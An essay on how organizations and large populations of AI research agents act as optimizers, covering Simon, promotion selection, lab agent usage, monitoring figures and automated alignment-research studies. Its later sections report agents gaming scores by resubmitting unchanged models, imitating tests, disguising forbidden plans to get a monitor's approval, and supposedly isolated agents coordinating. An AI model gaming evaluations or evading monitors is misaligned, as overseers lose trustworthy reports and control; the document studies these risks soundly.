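A firm uses fewer open contests and more instructions. Herbert Simon argued that the people in a firm have too little knowledge, attention and time to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality, and "satisfice", from which satisficers get their name, is also his word. In his account, an organization makes up for these limits by shrinking each person's decision. Managers break a goal into smaller goals and give each member a few facts and rules to reason from. A purchasing clerk, for example, only has to find a supplier and doesn't have to ask whether the firm should build the product.

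Simon explained in 1962 why dividing work into stable pieces helps, using the example of two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. The first has to assemble the whole watch without stopping, because it falls to pieces if he puts it down to answer the telephone. The second makes blocks of ten parts, joins ten blocks into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted he loses a few minutes' work, while the first man loses nearly everything he has done. If the telephone rings on average once for every 100 parts they add, the first man needs about 2,000 times as many operations to finish a watch.

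The laboratory's script works like the second watchmaker. It keeps only changes that leave the program working, so an assistant that fails wastes one step. Ought's relay programmers had no such working stages to build on, and each began by sorting out what the previous one had left unfinished. Simon's remedy requires a job that can be divided into stable blocks, however, and Wentworth objected that hard problems often can't be.

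Dividing a firm's goal among departments also divides its employees' loyalties. In 1958, Simon and DeWitt Dearborn asked 23 executives to read the same description of a company and name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Departments differ on what matters, like the ten reviewers who each keep the results they like, and this makes the firm a weaker optimizer of any single goal.

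### Promotion as a selector

Firms also select people. *Unconscious Economics*, an online essay, distinguishes three ways incentives change behaviour. People may respond to them deliberately. They may drift, without noticing, towards whatever brought them rewards before. Or the people who already behave in the rewarded way may gain influence, while everyone goes on as before. The essay argues that economics courses teach the first and neglect the other two, and that the third is probably the most important.

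Its example is a sales team that earns commission on each sale and loses nothing when customers complain. Salespeople who exaggerate will sell more, get promoted, and end up setting policies that they may sincerely find reasonable. Suppose one salesperson in ten exaggerates, and exaggerators are twice as likely to win each promotion. They then make up 18% of the first level of managers, 31% of the second, 47% of the third and 64% of the fourth, even though nobody has become less honest.

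The essay offers this as an explanation and doesn't measure the effect in real firms. The effect's strength depends on how much people differ, how closely promotion follows the flawed measure, and whether anything else counteracts it. For example, a firm that loses customers because of exaggeration has a reason to change its commissions. The argument does refute the common belief that a system made of honest people can't act dishonestly. One reader added that good character alone is no protection, because people must understand what a system selects for before they can resist it.

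### A corporation that plays Go

Some writers conclude that corporations are already superintelligent. An online post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations*, argues that human organizations "have a lot of optimization power" and that economists routinely treat them as having preferences. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that a firm is far better than any individual at work that many people can do in parallel, but only about as good as its best member at work that can't be done in parallel.

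He imagined a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could find its strongest player, but thousands of employees advising that player would add little, so the world champion would still win. In 1999, Garry Kasparov similarly won an internet chess game against the rest of the world. Thousands of people can work on separate parts of an airliner, however, so Boeing's best aircraft is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone.

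Yudkowsky thought that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a firm is following, and firms often seem less clever than their own chief executives. Prediction markets can pool forecasts of events that can soon be checked, but nobody knows a comparable way to pool strategic judgment. A firm's members also have their own interests. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because it could put them in prison, and employees will do only so much to keep the firm alive. Rival firms, governments and public opinion also limit what firms can do.

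This is a good argument against treating the firm as one very clever agent, and it is consistent with the comparisons of AI agents by Kim and colleagues, in which teams did best on work that divides easily. However, the Google engineers whose AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go did so by turning a contest that people can't divide up into an engineering project that they can, rather than by pooling their own Go skill. A firm with enough engineers and computers may therefore get past the limit by building something that isn't subject to it, which would also be the purpose of an organization of AI researchers.

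AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* takes a position close to Yudkowsky's. It describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense, closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, in which many ordinary minds together outperform any single one.

### From people to AI models

Selection works in much the same way in AI systems, because it does not depend on what the parts intend. A laboratory that keeps the AI-written papers with the most positive results, and trains its next assistants on them, repeats the selection process in Smaldino and McElreath's model. The model's 10,000 generations would take 100,000 years at ten years per academic generation, but about 27 years if the laboratory retrained its assistants every day.

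Firms and AI systems both lose information in handovers. *The UFAI among us*, a post that compares corporations with AI systems, observes that firms pass information down a hierarchy well and up it badly, and are even worse at combining many weak clues held by different people. An AI worker can send its full notes to the coordinator, but a coordinator that reads a thousand sets of full notes has no time left to plan. Summaries take less time to read but lose information, and a coordinator that rates confident summaries more highly will select for them.

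The Arbital article lists reasons not to expect AI systems to share the limits of firms. A firm can't speed up its thinking by hiring, but an AI system can run on faster hardware. People have to explain themselves in words, while a single larger model could hold a whole problem at once. AI systems can also improve the basic ways their parts think, but firms can hardly change how their employees think. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, adds that a company could copy and merge AI workers, whereas a human firm can't copy its best manager. He gave this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right. But copying alone would remove one of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that firms are weak, because the copies could all pursue the same goal.

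Shared training also changes what happens when workers object. Suppose a fraud needs the help of ten employees, each of whom has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all ten will help only about 11% of the time. If they are copies of one model that always decide alike, all ten will help 80% of the time. Deciding alike can also improve safety, since every copy of a model that reliably refuses will refuse, and the firm can't find another copy that is more willing. However, the firm can reword the task or switch to another developer's model.

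An employee who refuses a task can also resign, warn a regulator or talk to a journalist, and the firm has to consider that before assigning the task. An AI assistant whose session ends after one refusal poses no such risk, unless the laboratory records refusals and gives the record to someone outside the project who can stop the work.

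## Very large populations of AI research assistants

A thousand AI research assistants is no longer a large population. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on AI's role in its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, counting only the company's most-used internal platform.

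If each agent spends a few hours on a bounded task, none of them looks like a strong optimizer. Together they work 720,000 hours a day, which is about 360 years of full-time work for one person. *How large of an army could you make*, an online post that estimates what copies of a human-level AI could do, puts the work of all the world's AI capabilities researchers at 547 years a day, assuming there are 200,000 of them. The two quantities are now of the same order, although an hour of an agent's work isn't worth an hour of a researcher's and nobody has a reliable way to convert between them.

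### How much of the research the agents do

Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its own work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

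In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided a partial outside check with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. People remain in control, and much of the gain comes from using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

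Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that the details could help other developers go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Employees who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how a twelvefold gain for individuals could only double the pace of the whole. If a share s of a job stays at its old speed and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole job goes

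1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. With k = 12, a total of 1.9 implies that s is about 48%. Nearly half of the work would still run at its old pace, and even unlimited assistants could not push the total much past 2.1. This is a crude estimate, because the 12 is a self-reported figure for the newest model and the 1.9 is an average over a year. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, so the slow share may be shrinking.

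Before METR's report, estimates of this relationship differed widely. In April, Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers work five times as fast would double overall progress. Anthropic's estimate implied that doubling progress would take a speedup of about 40 times. The November figures fall between the two, though a self-reported productivity gain isn't the same as working faster.

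### One choice among thirty thousand

If the laboratory gave 30,000 agents the same problem and kept the best answer, that choice would supply about 15 bits of selection. If answer quality were normally distributed, the best answer would be about 4.1 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.2 for a thousand agents.

Those figures assume that the answers vary independently, but answers from copies of one model don't. In the simplest statistical model, the quality of each answer is the sum of a part that all the copies share and a part specific to that copy. If the copies' errors correlate at 0.75, the shared part accounts for three-quarters of the variance, and choosing among the copies can't improve it. The remaining quarter of the variance has a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.5 times the total, so the gain from selection is half what it would be with independent answers.

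| Correlation between copies | Expected best of 30,000 (standard deviations) | Independent researchers who would do as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.1 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | about 300 |
| 0.75 | 2.05 | about 30 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 6 or 7 |

Nobody has measured this correlation for research agents, and it surely differs between tasks. But at any plausible value, making the agents more varied would help more than adding agents. A laboratory would also do better to spread its agents across projects. With a correlation of 0.75, if it put 300 agents on each of a hundred projects, the best result on each project would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, which is most of the gain from putting all 30,000 agents on one project.

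Repeated rounds make the correlation matter less. If a round takes eight hours, a month has 90 rounds, and each can start from the last winner. Assuming the gains add up, which they seldom do completely, the project gains 90 × 2.05, or about 185. An unselected project of the same length has a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5, so the selected project ends more than 19 standard deviations above the average. Without any correlation it would end about 39 above, but both results are far beyond what unselected work would produce.

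The shared part can also add up. Suppose the copies misjudge one thing in the same way every time, making each round's result one shared standard deviation (0.87) worse. Over 90 rounds, the project loses 78 of its 185. If the fault doesn't affect the score, the laboratory's log will still show the full gain.

### Who picks the winners

A population this size has several selectors. Automatic tests and benchmarks discard most failures, reviewing models read what passes, and people look at some of what is left. Managers decide which projects get computing power, judging them by the laboratory's goals, above all building a better next model.

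People are the slowest of these selectors. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got merged. The company came close to the target in the tenth month, by which time the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

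The company coped partly with more human review, but mostly by moving review to AI tools. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Since the total number of changes tripled, the number that no person reviewed must have risen about ninefold.

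He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reverted no larger a share of changes than before, and authors were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But these coarse measures miss slow damage to the code, and the researchers treated them with caution. They also pointed to Goodhart's law, since the count of merged changes recorded the speed-up but not the thinning of review. The company had modern code and unlimited AI budgets, so its gains are probably near the upper end of what firms achieve. Its review problem isn't unusual. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become its new bottleneck.

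Review of scientific papers is under similar strain. Kostakos (2026) observes in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle. Because of AI, reviewers can no longer treat careful prose as a sign of careful work. He expects AI systems to eventually both write and review the papers.

AI reviewers are fast enough, but they tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers made, 81.8% were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a large trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26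 conference, where 49.4% of the people surveyed agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

Shared blind spots matter more as the population grows. Suppose that 3 of 30,000 results are real breakthroughs, and 300 are mistakes that look like breakthroughs. A reviewing model that passes every real one and catches 95% of the mistakes lets 15 mistakes through, so five out of six accepted breakthroughs are false. Adding agents would produce more breakthroughs and more mistakes without changing that proportion. A second reviewer with unrelated blind spots would cut the 15 mistakes to about one, but a copy of the first reviewer might not remove any.

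Anthropic also runs monitors that look for dangerous behaviour rather than poor research. One checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reads records afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. The agents made over 200 million decisions in an average week that month. A person can understand 50 cases a week properly, but people will seldom see what the automatic filters miss.

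### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

Alignment research is the work safety researchers would most like to hand to such a population. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten known faults of language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Most of the researchers are connected with Anthropic, and their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

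For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each of them repeating the same cycle:

1. Read the survey and a shared leaderboard of earlier results.
2. Choose a method for training the fault out of a small language model, and describe it in a short paper.
3. Wait for a monitoring model to approve the code.
4. Train the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.
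5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the score.

Each agent started every cycle in a fresh session, with only a file of notes about what it had tried. The score measured how far the training had moved the model towards perfect results on three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

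Scores rose on all ten faults. The top method also beat the untrained model for all ten on a further test that the agents did not know about. It mostly kept working when an auditing program tried to provoke the fault in conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized against only one test, the gains did not carry over, so the quality of the selector mattered.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on a proposal for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150. Chen and colleagues did not consider the comparison fair, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally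 good, noise in the scoring would still have put the top one about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above the average.

The agents were far from independent. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used training on preferences. Giving the agents a person's idea to start from didn't improve their results. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judging model rated as novel, the winning method did much better on power seeking in the conversational audit but worse on sycophancy, so variety can help but doesn't always.

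The researchers' monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Such resubmission is best-of-n selection on pure noise, and it was the only kind of cheating that got a method into the top three. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of the methods the paper reports came from a cheating attempt, but Chen and colleagues noted that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

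In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data and reached an alignment score of 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A weaker model can evidently do useful work on a stronger one when people have already defined the faults and built the tests. The researchers listed unknown faults first among the ways the approach could fail, because agents have nothing to optimize against without a test.

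### Two rejected papers

Agents do much worse on questions without a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments to write a publishable paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper. They could judge it in detail, but they knew that an AI had written it.

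Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, run hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem without help, which surprised most of the collaborators who had predicted the outcome. But the agents showed poor judgment. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, got a weak result and dropped it. Neither changed direction significantly after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

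A second copy of the model refereed each draft, and the agents also sent drafts to outside AI reviewing tools. The copy never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained many of the objections the human experts raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the one outside tool that was lenient.

Kirgis and colleagues concluded that agents may be better at judging research than at producing it, which would make it easier to select among a large population's results. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so the results can't distinguish a reviewer with good judgment from one that rejects everything.

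More copies might not have helped much. In another run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes, which suggests that even models from different developers share a large part of their error. Choosing the best of a hundred such papers would also require an expert to spend days on each. The sample is very small, and stronger models have appeared since. The agents did begin with ideas close to those of the human researchers, so a little more persistence might have changed the result.

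### When every copy makes the same mistake

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the missing score is especially dangerous in alignment research. A plan to have AI systems align their successors could fail through sabotage, or because nobody finds a solution. If nobody finds a solution, people at least know that they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither the people nor the agents notice. The developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't.

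This can happen even if no agent has bad intentions. Some alignment questions are vague, and people can't easily tell good answers to them from bad ones. Agreement among the agents doesn't settle such a question either, because copies that share a misconception will all vote for it.

### Useful before dangerous

The optimistic case is that AI systems can do a great deal of research before they become able to overpower people. Christiano made this argument in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He expected early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large collaborations, which would at first include many people. He also argued that checking research is usually much easier than producing it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, described in 2025 a "sweet spot" in which systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but not to take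 control. He wanted developers to use that period for safety work, and thought conceptual research would be harder to hand over to AI than experiments because people have fewer ways to check it.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports both men on measurable faults. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues offers some support for the claim that checking is easier, since the human reviewers identified the flaws with confidence, but this support is weaker because those reviewers had already done the research. A laboratory that asks 30,000 agents questions that no person has worked on won't have such reviewers.

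The sweet spot helps only if developers use it for safety work. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. If agents were spread in proportion to computing power, about 3,600 out of 30,000 would be working on safety.

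### Twenty-five years in a row

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued in 2022 that the number of researchers may not be what limits alignment research. He thought the work of observing how existing models behave can mostly be divided among many people working at once, but that finding the right concepts mostly has to happen in order, because each generation of researchers has to grow up with the last generation's ideas before it can see what is wrong with them. He compared this to general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thought needed someone to work on the problem for years.

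In his toy example, solving alignment takes 25 years of work that has to happen in order, and powerful AI is 26 years away. Research that brings powerful AI two years closer makes success impossible, even if it also completes 900 researcher-years of parallel work.

One reply is that AI copies think faster than people. *How large of an army could you make* accepts that adding people cannot always replace giving each person more time. It notes that a billion people with one second each could not solve an olympiad problem, while one person with a billion seconds (about 31 years) could. But its author expected each copy to run at least 100 times as fast as a person, so 25 years of thinking would take three months or less.

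Experiments also have to happen in order if each is to build on the last. The agents studied by Chen and colleagues trained each model for about 30 minutes, so five agents working in parallel could in principle train models for 150 methods in 15 hours, with 30 rounds in which to learn from one another. If a fault showed up only after three days of running, the same 30 rounds would take 90 days, however fast the agents thought. With 150 machines, the laboratory could run every experiment at once and finish in three days, but it would then be picking the best of 150 methods, none of which built on another. Chen and colleagues expect such slow feedback to make alignment improve more slowly than general ability, which is easier to measure.

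Soares's argument is strongest for conceptual work and weakest for the kind of experiment that agents already do well. It also matters for safety in a way he did not point out, because a population that must work in long chains to make progress on hard problems goes through many more rounds of selection. The effects of selection can therefore accumulate most in the most valuable research.

### Whether the research goal is enough

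Some critics doubt that any arrangement of small tasks can keep such a population a mild optimizer if it is meant to solve a hard problem. If Barnett and Gillen are right that an AI doing new science will behave as if it is pursuing the result, then a population of 30,000 agents dividing that work will still behave this way as a whole, through the leaderboard, notes and reviews that connect them.

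The agents of Chen and colleagues behaved this way as a group. The monitor did not let them copy a stronger model's behaviour, so they built training data from the small model's own output. On two of the faults, they switched to a different kind of training when it began to score better. Each agent could carry a plan from one session to the next only in its notes, but the group worked to improve one score for two days and found ways around rules and dead ends. When the researchers removed the forum where the agents read one another's results, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1% in a single comparison, so the connections between agents probably contributed to the improvement.

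The agents of Kirgis and colleagues behaved differently, lowering their aims and stopping early when they met obstacles. Their goal was at least as ambitious, but they had no score that rose with each small improvement, and no process discarded the attempts that gave up. The two studies set different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it counts against the claim that a hard research goal is enough to make agents pursue it with determination. This is only weakly reassuring, because laboratories have good reason to build agents that give up less easily.

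Developers also can't assume that copies will stay as separate as intended. In August 2026, METR reported that large numbers of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had coordinated.

For now, people at the laboratories choose the problems, but that may not last, because models are getting better at choosing. Anthropic compared a model's choice of the next step in research sessions with the choice a person had made. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a gentic.news summary of the company's June report. If figures like these hold up, laboratories in a hurry will be tempted to let agents choose their own next tasks, and the population will then select among the candidates as well as produce them.
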